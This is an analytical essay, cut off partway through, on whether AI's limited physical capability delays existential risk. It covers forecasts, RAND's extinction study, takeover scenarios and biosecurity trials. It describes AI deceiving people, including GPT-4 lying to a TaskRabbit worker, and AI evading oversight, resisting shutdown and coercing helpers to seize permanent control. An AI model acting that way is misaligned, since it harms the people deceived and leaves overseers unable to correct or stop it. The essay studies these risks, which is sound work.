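# Is present-day AI close enough to acting in the physical world to be an existential threat, and how should the timeline be judged?

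## What is in dispute, and which event is being dated

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the argument about it is over whether engineers can build a machine more intelligent than any person, and whether that machine would have goals its makers never wanted. A separate objection is that AI is not yet an existential threat because it cannot act in the physical world. AI systems now write software and break into computer networks, but people still dig the ore, lay the cables and replace the burnt-out transformers. On this view, AI will not become an existential threat until machines can mine, build, repair and fight without human help.

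Gyges (2026) objects in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that present AI almost constantly needs a lot of electricity, hardware and maintenance, all of it from humans, so people who are unhappy with an AI can turn it off. Gyges says the verdict would change if an AI could get its own electricity and parts and had its own warehouse with tall fencing and armed guards, but thinks nobody is anywhere close to that.

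Gyges was writing in late November 2026, after an autumn of public warnings from people who build AI. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the work of getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. VandeHei and Allen (2026) printed all three statements the following morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

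These forecasts differ. Coxon's decade ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in September 2036. Marks included outcomes other than extinction, and only Hubinger gave a number. Hubinger's figure is a minimum, but the title of Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) gives a flat 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a much nearer date. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Amodei thinks AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. That would be a disaster, but it is a different event from the death of everyone, and a person could expect an internet takeover in 2027 while thinking extinction is decades away.

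Critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them. VandeHei and Allen had been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened, though they concede that nobody can validate warnings this vague. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also thinks the fear is sincere, but he doubts that people who know AI know much about war. He says he has never seen anyone in that camp explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence (an AI better than the best humans at just about everything) would go from having a motive to annihilating humanity. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, makes a similar complaint from a physicist's standpoint, writing that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer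 science and only two or three paragraphs on the killing.

If Marcus and Kaveh are right about that literature, its weakest part is its treatment of matter, distance and machinery. That should lower confidence in a date like 2030, but it matters much less for 2040, when the machinery may be quite different.

### Catastrophe, and acting in the physical world

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An example of the second is a world in which people survive but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can ever take that power back. People use "doom" more loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Under the definition above, a collapse counts only if people never recover from it,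 and a loss of control counts only if it is permanent and drastically reduces humanity's prospects.

This matters when someone quotes a number. Axios lists Amodei at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, Elon Musk at around 20%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, along with Hinton's remark that anybody who produces such figures is "just making a wild guess". None of these estimates has a date, and they may not refer to the same outcome. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) is clearer about the outcome, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving gives no deadline, so this figure doesn't conflict with Hubinger's. Someone could consistently believe that the chance is 12% by 2036 and 50% in the long run.

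Physical-world capability is what an AI system can do to physical things through robots, vehicles, laboratories, industrial equipment or people who follow its instructions. People count because an AI that hires an electrician to install a generator ends up with a generator, just as it would if it had steered a robot, although the electrician can refuse, ask questions or call the police. The claim that AI cannot act in the physical world is therefore literally false. The defensible claim is that AI cannot yet get much done there without human cooperation. How much this limit protects people depends on the route to catastrophe, since some routes may need no robots.

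### Three meanings of "threat"

"AI is an existential threat" can mean that today's systems could cause a catastrophe, that their successors could, or that people need to start preparing now. People on opposite sides of the dispute are often discussing different claims.

Hardly anyone argues that today's systems are an existential threat. VandeHei and Allen say that nobody is warning of an imminent high-level threat, and Hubinger, in Maxwell's account, calls the current risks low. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment cited by Axios, present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios also lists what an AI would have to get much better at first: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Only access to real-world systems relates directly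 to having a body, so if the list is right, the lack of a body is just one of several reasons today's AI falls short.

The warnings are about successors to present-day AI. Hubinger worries that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which does not exist yet. Gyges's point about the plug is correct for present machines, but it doesn't establish what later machines will depend on. Extending it to them requires a premise about how long the dependence will last, and Gyges offers only the judgment that it is nowhere near ending.

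Whether to prepare now depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive and how long the preparations take. If safeguards need eight years of research and diplomacy, and there is a one-in-ten chance that dangerous systems arrive within that time, a society that starts today has a one-in-ten chance of finishing too late. Waiting until the danger is visible can only raise that chance. This holds even if the society's best guess for the arrival is thirty years away. Someone can therefore doubt that the danger is near and still support precautions. Kaveh, for example, calls extinction within the decade highly unrealistic, but says in the same essay that this is no argument against understanding AI better before developing it much further.

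"Not today", then, doesn't license "nothing to do yet" without a timeline in between, and a timeline has to be a timeline of something.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposed dating the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died, starting with whatever chips, power plants, factories and robots were already in place. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, offered this as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence". People were arguing over whether that had already arrived, and she thought the term was too vague to be worth the argument.

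From its first day without people, an AI civilization would need robots under the control of AI systems to run the power stations, mend the lines that supply its data centres, and maintain the buildings. Because everything wears out, the robots would eventually have to replace parts as well as repair them. If they couldn't, the civilization would lose power and shut down, however much it knew about physics.

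The AI systems could at first fit more copies of themselves on the chips they already had, by training smaller models to imitate the larger ones or by making their code more efficient. Cotra expects these gains to run out. After that, more copies would require more hardware. Robots would mine high-purity quartz, factories would turn it into silicon wafers, lithography machines would print circuits onto the wafers, and construction robots would build new data centres and the power sources to run them. The same supply chain would also have to produce the robots and their spare parts.

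"Indefinitely" adds further requirements, because a population that keeps growing will exhaust particular mines and energy sources and have to find others. Its industry may also heat or pollute its surroundings, and a geomagnetic storm could knock out its grid. Cotra thinks handling all this would take science well beyond what humans know. Her definition doesn't require humanoid robots, and she thinks the eventual hardware might be unrecognisable, perhaps microscopic machines that copy themselves in hours, as bacteria do.

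The definition does require deployment. An AI able to run a power station does not count while humans are still running it, because the robots would not be there on the morning after. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who thinks otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the chain and nobody can tell whether they are indispensable.

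Cotra's milestone resembles Gyges's warehouse, except that it doesn't include armed guards, because no humans remain in her thought experiment. Self-sufficiency therefore tests whether AI could outlive humanity. An AI population might pass that test and still lose a war against humans, or have no goal of starting one.

Cotra ties AI self-sufficiency to extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would also destroy themselves. The argument assumes an AI that wants to go on existing and judges its own position correctly. An AI that misjudged its position, or a group of people with an AI-designed pathogen, would not be held back in the same way. The argument is good for the case that worries Cotra most, in which AI systems have goals of their own that they mean to go on pursuing.

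Cotra says the argument about self-sufficiency does not carry over to takeover. AI systems could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. They might also take control of the world and keep it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks, just as human rulers have always depended on other people to grow food and dig coal. Since a lasting takeover could be an existential catastrophe without human extinction, self-sufficiency is a late marker of danger, and Cotra warns against waiting for it before putting controls in place. She chose it over takeover because people disagree about what counts as a takeover.

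### How many people an AI population still needs

The obvious way to weaken the milestone of AI needing nobody is to let some people live. The question is then how many people a given AI population needs, and whether those people need to know anything. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, covers this version at some length. Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has reported for years on self-driving cars and delivery robots.

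Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions of people. She would like someone to go through the whole chain, from chip factories to power stations, and record what humans do and what machines do. At a later stage, she imagines a thousand people doing unskilled work alongside millions of robots. The people would wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI directs them. The AI would by then have the expertise that people supply today.

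Lee accepts the earpieces but doesn't think a thousand people would be enough. His objection is about geography as much as skill. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, and robots there can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be at the mine to do the other 1%. The same goes for climbing a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, or getting into a crawl space to connect one. A few people in one town cannot cover jobs scattered across the planet. He first says tens of millions of people would be needed, then admits he doesn't know whether it is millions or hundreds of millions. His figure happens to match Cotra's estimate for the present, but his assumes that AI already makes all the high-level decisions.

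The number of workers an AI depends on matters because tens of millions of people in many countries can notice that something is wrong and stop work, and no conspiracy could include them all. Cotra points out that once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough to keep it running. An AI in that position would still fail her original test, but it would be very hard to unplug.

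### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Three months after the January post, Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) replaced the single line with a scale. In this scale, *h* is the share of output a sector of the economy would lose if all its people were removed, and *m* is the share it would lose if all its AI were removed instead.

- Adequacy is the first point at which *h* falls below 100%. The machines can just barely produce something alone.
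- Parity is the first point at which *m* is greater than *h*. Losing the AI now hurts more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which *h* is negative. Removing the people raises output.

The two shares need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery and by 100% without people, since the machines still need operators. Agriculture has therefore not reached even adequacy, after centuries of mechanisation. Chess is fully automated, since a human partner no longer improves a chess program's play. By definition, parity also implies adequacy. The loss from removing the machines cannot exceed 100%, so if it is greater than the loss from removing the people, that second loss must be below 100%.

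Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power plants. In April 2026 she thought research had probably not reached adequacy, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that it had. She expected that giant teams of AI agents with no human researchers would get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. Her median dates for parity were early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production.

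In the same Planned Obsolescence post, she links the two sectors by arguing that AI research without humans would produce systems that can learn new skills, including controlling robots, from far less data than current ones need. After that, production would mostly depend on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. She thinks that at production supremacy, the far end of this progression, every country would depend on a fully automated military and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

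Production adequacy is a slightly lower bar than self-sufficiency. Suppose a fifth of the world's AI chips fail each year, and the factories, with all the people gone, can replace only a twentieth. Production is adequate because output is above zero, but the AI population is shrinking. To be self-sufficient, it would have to more than replace its losses.

That gap may explain why Cotra's dates differ. In the debate with Lee, she gives a 50% chance of self-sufficiency within ten years, while her median for production parity is only about six years after the April post. She may expect an interval between the two, or she may have changed her mind. She was revising her views on software at the time. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged her January forecasts much too conservative. Her median had been that by the end of the year the best model would succeed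 about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five, though the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. None of those tasks involved a robot, so her underestimate is relevant to only part of what self-sufficiency requires.

### The forecasts

In January, Cotra thought fully self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not would within ten. For example, she thought that if a super-plague killed everyone in the first quarter of 2036, AI would probably survive and keep growing for centuries. She expects software and physical industry to automate in parallel.

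Lee thinks twenty years is the earliest plausible date, and gives less than a 10% chance that it happens by then. His median is fifty years, and he puts 10% or 20% on never, chiefly because he has watched physical machines take far longer than expected to become cheap, durable and numerous. He and Cotra use the same definition, so they disagree about the timing itself. Cotra thinks the event will probably have happened by 2036, which Lee would find astonishing.

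A horizon of ten to fifteen years falls between Cotra's and Lee's, a few years from hers and more than three decades from Lee's. Counting from 2026, it means a median between 2036 and 2041, and so at least a 50% chance that the event happens before 2041. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance by 2046. Anyone who offers "ten to fifteen years" as the sceptical answer is either much closer to Cotra than they may realise or has a more demanding event in mind, such as production supremacy or extinction.

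Some forecasters give much earlier dates for events that need no factories. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. That is close to Cotra's research parity and, if anything, a little harder to reach, so the gap of about three years from her April median is again a real disagreement. AI progressed quickly in the seven months between the two forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% probability that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even with such AI, the world could still need tens of millions of people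 in mines, power stations and chip factories.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, in VandeHei and Allen | AI kills all humans | Above 10% by September 2036 |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50%, no date |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
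| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |

Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The choice of event also matters on longer horizons. Lee's median forecast for robots that can do everything people do at a reasonable cost is fifty years, or about 2076. When Cotra asks him about an AI directing people through cameras and earpieces, he agrees that it could in theory run a whole society that way a decade or more earlier, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. His forecast for robots therefore implies a date of around 2066 or earlier for the AI-run society.

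## Ask how much physical capability each route to catastrophe needs

The case for not worrying about extinction until robots are much better comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing everyone would take a great deal of physical action.
2. An AI can act physically only through robots.
3. Robots good enough for the work are many years away.
4. So AI is not an existential threat until those robots exist.

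Even if all three premises of the argument from missing hands are true, its conclusion goes too far, because the premises concern only extinction and leave out a permanent loss of human power. The second premise is false, since an AI could hire an electrician or take over the tractors, pumps and power stations that already run on software. On the third premise, whether a robot is good enough depends on the task, since carrying a box across a warehouse takes far less capability than rebuilding a chip factory.

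A sceptic can repair the argument by replacing "robots" with "physical help of any kind that the AI can rely on". The repaired argument is harder to dismiss, because an AI might find one person to run an errand but still be unable to get ten million people to do something most of them would hate. Assessing this version requires asking, for each route to catastrophe, how much physical work it involves, who would do it, and whether it would kill everyone or leave survivors who could rebuild.

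Axios divides the feared routes to catastrophe into two kinds: people using a powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. People who use AI as a weapon provide the physical action as well as the motive, so the argument that AI lacks physical capability applies mainly to loss of control.

### Noah Smith's change of mind

The economics blogger Noah Smith made a version of this argument soon after ChatGPT came out, in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He listed six ways humanity could die fairly quickly: nuclear war, bioweapons, other weapons of mass destruction, mass suicide, extermination by robots and environmental catastrophe. He could find no plausible way for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to cause any of them, because it could only talk. He argued that it might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but only by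 repeating what was already in books and papers, so it was no worse than a good search engine.

Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith was much more worried. He had overlooked that computer code is a language too. A model that can write and run programs can affect whatever programs control, which includes much of the physical world.

Robots had little to do with Smith's change of mind. He still thinks a robot uprising is some way off, because an AI that meant to replace people would need the whole chain from mines to chip factories to robot plants, and he calls present robotics "still fairly rudimentary". He expects AI to need people as its agents in the physical world for years. He also expects an AI able to run that chain to see that it would gain more from peaceful coexistence than from genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more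 peaceful. How people behave is thin evidence of how an AI would. But he no longer concludes that the limits of robotics keep us safe. He now puts engineered pathogens at the top of his list of dangers, and has added a breakdown of farm software as a lesser worry.

### People as an AI's hands

Researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to hire a person to get it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that the model pretended to be a human with poor eyesight and tricked a worker from the errand service TaskRabbit into helping. Even a model that is now several generations old could find a person to act for it and lie to get their help. But this was one harmless task, and the researchers had told the model to hire someone.

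Holden Karnofsky, who writes about long-term risks from AI, takes the idea further in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If that many skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilization through the internet, Karnofsky argues, we would have good reason to worry, even though none of them could touch anything here. The copies could earn money from research and trading, operate equipment remotely, and recruit people through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. Their human allies could rent land and servers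 under their own names, and the authorities would have trouble telling these operations from ordinary businesses.

Karnofsky assumes that the AI copies want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, because he is asking only whether they could win. Hundreds of millions of copies could plan and pay for a great deal, but many of the physical steps would still depend on people who might refuse or tell others. An AI could hide its purpose by splitting the work into tasks that look innocent, as smugglers do when they hire drivers who don't know what they are carrying. This would work for renting a warehouse or installing servers. It would work less well for seizing an army's weapons, and very badly for anything that would kill the helpers' own families, if the helpers found out in time.

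In 2023, Smith raised two objections to the idea that a model could talk people into destroying themselves. One was that this would have to be among the very first bad things it persuaded anyone to do, because any smaller harm would put people on guard. The other was that if somebody is willing to release a bioweapon for money, a zealot or despot will eventually pay them, with or without AI.

The point about being on guard looks weaker now. In September 2026 Axios cited recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and companies kept releasing more capable models. Karnofsky had expected something like this, with scattered incidents but none bad enough to make the world give up AI. Smith's point about zealots is right about where the weakness lies, but the danger also depends on how many people try and how well they plan, and AI could increase both.

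An AI could rely on human help more for ruling people than for exterminating them. Plenty of people have worked for dictators they hated, but far fewer would knowingly help to kill everyone. An AI with enough money, leverage and willing allies might therefore permanently disempower humanity with few or no robots.

### Machines that already run on software

Smith's farm scenario requires no new physical capability because farms already use machines that software controls. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and Smith expects AI to be writing all of it fairly soon. An AI could then stop the machines by sending out a malicious update or by breaking in and wiping the code. If people no longer learned to program, they might be unable to restart them. To show that the skill can fade, Smith cites an Anthropic experiment in which software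 developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had done a few minutes before. That effect is far smaller than a generation losing the ability to program, though it points in that direction.

Smith doesn't rank this among his main fears, because no company has a monopoly on AI. If one AI sabotaged the harvesters, people could ask another to repair them, unless all the AIs colluded or the attacker had locked everybody out.

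The death toll could still be enormous. In Cotra's farming example, yields fall by well over 90% without machinery, and a loss anywhere near that size would starve billions if it lasted more than a season. The likely result is a collapse that some people survive, because many millions live on farms that use little machinery, and some food stocks would last long enough for others to learn to farm without it.

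Much the same goes for attacks on power grids, water supplies or communications. In a RAND Corporation exercise on one such attack, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that they urgently wanted to know who was behind it, because the international response would depend on the answer. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, but it suggests one way a software failure could escalate, since a government that blamed the wrong country might start a war.

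### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND's May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilization as success. They reasoned through hypothetical cases and did the arithmetic, but did not estimate when an AI might be able to cause extinction.

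AI would not need robots to cause a nuclear war, because launch crews and missiles already exist. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three routes that the RAND team considered. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or falsified technical data. Or it might gain control without permission, most likely through computer networks.

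Even so, the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. If an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there would be too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The weapons' limited power protects humanity here, so better robots would make little difference unless they then hunted the survivors.

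The climate scenario was stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. Vermeer calculates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving as far as the poles. RAND's report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. The physical work is on the scale of a major chemical industry, and somebody would have to hide it from international monitors. It would also require either human workers who didn't know its purpose or robots able to run heavy industry.

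From the three cases the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer concludes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Only the ability to operate without maintainers clearly requires robots, or something that can do their work. An AI might gain control of physical systems through a network, and the item about persuasion implies that people would do some of the work.

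The team picked dangers that people already know about, and an AI much cleverer than its members might think of others or combine the known ones. According to the report, a less lethal pathogen could still cause extinction if nuclear strikes followed on the places where people had survived. The study also leaves out takeover, which is a larger gap. Invaders have seldom had to kill more than a small part of a population before the rest gave in. An AI that won permanent control this way would already have caused an existential catastrophe, and if it also wanted people dead, it could take centuries to kill them. RAND's findings are therefore some reassurance about sudden extinction by known means, but not about a permanent loss of control.

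### Engineered pathogens

For disease, the RAND team could neither establish a likely extinction risk nor rule one out. A single pathogen would almost certainly leave survivors. Vermeer points out that if one killed 99.99% of people, more than 800,000 would still be alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill all but one in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably get close to total lethality. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach and kill them. The report concludes that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots for this kind of physical work.

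Somebody first has to make the pathogens. Smith imagines a near future in which AI designs viruses and robots run the laboratories. A terrorist strips the safeguards from a capable model and has it break into laboratories around the world, which then produce and release many different viruses. Smith says he is no expert in biology and doesn't know whether this is possible. His scenario needs laboratories that can turn a computer file into a finished virus without anybody noticing. Until those exist, a person has to do the laboratory work, and it matters a great deal how skilled that person must be.

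Smith was alarmed partly by a test of practical laboratory problem-solving. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

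Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn much of the skill by watching someone else.

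So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their result is evidence against a very large benefit to beginners from mid-2025 models, but it can't support much more than that, and they warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one project, so in those respects they had it easier than a real attacker would. But they had no access to their AI models outside the sessions and were not allowed to study at home, and both general models and specialised biology tools have improved since. Five beginners also finished the core tasks with only the internet to help them, so inexperience makes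 these tasks hard but not impossible.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments exaggerate that barrier. They dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded in the complex chemistry needed to build an explosive. Building an explosive is different from making a virus, and one success doesn't show how many others gave up. But the example suggests that a fanatic may be far more persistent than a paid volunteer.

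A new pathogen capable of threatening the human species would more likely come from well-funded experts, whom the trial did not study, so Anthropic's own assessments are more relevant here. Its CB-1 threshold is for models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold is for novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 repeated this assessment in September, again with some uncertainty, and in November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November judgment but doubts that such tests would give advance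 warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Part of the protection now comes from restricting access. Anthropic offers the public Fable, which is the same model as Mythos with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This doesn't exclude everyone with dangerous plans. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by the company in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily, and Gounder complains that no law would have stopped it. Those scientists already had the training that Hong and colleagues' novices lacked. Axios adds that attackers could also use free, downloadable models from other companies.

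This route therefore depends more on trained people, who already exist, than on robots. A pandemic worse than any in history would not require further progress in robotics, although killing the last isolated communities might.

### A robot-run economy

The argument that AI is not yet a threat because it lacks physical capability is largely sound for one route to catastrophe. AI systems might displace people much as European settlers displaced Native Americans, by taking the land, energy and minerals for an economy that had no use for the previous inhabitants. Robots would have to do nearly all the work in such an economy, so the catastrophe could not happen before capable robots existed in large numbers. The result could be extinction or the survival of a few people with no prospects.

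*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI could kill everyone without any miraculous technology. The AI gains control of one country through a human figurehead, has robots build more robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world. The essay allows about a year for the building stage, and by the end of it the robots' economy has to be comparable to the whole world's. It gives no calculation to support that speed, and going from one working machine to millions may be the slowest part of the scenario.

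People might do much of the building themselves, however. RAND researchers warn that millions of mobile, dexterous robots with onboard computers, already in use for other purposes, could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They also think existing security practices could reduce the risk if owners applied them properly.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems might not need conventional robots. They might direct people and machines in laboratory research until they had produced tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. An AI could start with very little physical capability and end up with a great deal. Cotra finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might need a new approach that takes decades to develop. They disagree about how quickly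 systems far more intelligent than any person could discover radically new technology, and we can't settle that by studying existing robots.

| Route | Physical work | Who or what does it | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot-run economy | Mining, manufacturing, power, repair and probably fighting | Robots in very large numbers | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Engineered pathogens | Laboratory work and release, then reaching isolated survivors | Trained people or automated laboratories, then people or robots | Collapse, with extinction not ruled out |
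| Failure of farm and infrastructure software | Almost none | Machines already in use | Collapse |
| Nuclear weapons | Launching existing missiles | Crews and launch systems already in place | Collapse |
| Heat-trapping gases | Chemical production on a huge scale | Workers who don't know the purpose, or robots able to run heavy industry | Extinction, if nobody stops it in time |
| People acting for an AI | The ordinary work of running a society | People whom the AI pays, deceives or coerces | Permanent loss of control |

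### An AI that depends on its victims

The sceptic can grant that people could do an AI's physical work and still cite Cotra's point that an AI that killed them too early would shut down too. On this view, extinction has to wait until AI is self-sufficient, which requires robots.

This restrains only an AI that values its own survival or needs to survive to get what it wants. It doesn't restrain a terrorist, who might have no further use for the AI once it had finished its design work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* accepts that an AI could kill everyone and itself without robots, but treats robots as essential for any AI that intends to rule the planet after humans are gone.

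RAND's version of the objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on motive. Vermeer's team thought the first attack would leave survivors, so something would still have to kill them. By then, according to The Sociable's summary of the pathogen case, the infrastructure on which AI depends "would almost certainly shut down". Even an AI with no wish to live would then fail for lack of electricity. Terrorists would do no better if their own disease was killing them. Human misuse is therefore much more likely to end in collapse than in extinction, unless the first attack kills very nearly everyone. But the RAND team warns that such a small population would be far more vulnerable to any later catastrophe.

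Accidents don't depend on motive either. An AI with a strong interest in its own survival could still send out a faulty update that ruined a harvest, or misread a radar signal and help start a war. But Vermeer says none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a long, deliberate effort. If that is right, an accident could cause a collapse but would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

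Cotra accepts that the objection has no force against takeover. An AI that controlled its human workers could even have them build the robots that would replace them. Its dependence on human workers would help people mainly before a takeover, because the AI would have to take steps toward needing people less, and observers might see them. Cotra makes this point in Planned Obsolescence, where she imagines a Claude model trying to take over within months.

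## Measure what AI can do with machines today

A robot-run economy would need machines that could work for years in unfamiliar places without human help. The best robots of 2026 can sort car parts, fold towels and tie a knot in a rope. To judge how far they are from running an economy, it helps to know how they work, how often they fail, and how much people help them.

### From an instruction to a movement

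Most factory robots cannot adapt. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times because it is programmed to do only that. A robot that can adapt usually runs on two kinds of AI. A language model plans the job, and a robot control model turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

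Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, an early Google planner from April 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant getting a rag and going to the spill, but it couldn't move an arm. The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, converted a picture and an instruction into numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. It was the first vision-language-action model for robot control. Its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

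Suppose someone asks a robot to put a coffee mug in the dishwasher. A typical system would go about it like this:

1. The language model splits the job into steps: find the mug, pick it up, carry it over, set it in the rack.
2. It locates the mug in the camera image and chooses where to hold it. Google DeepMind (2025) uses a mug to illustrate its own planning model, which can pick a two-finger grasp on the handle and a safe path toward it.
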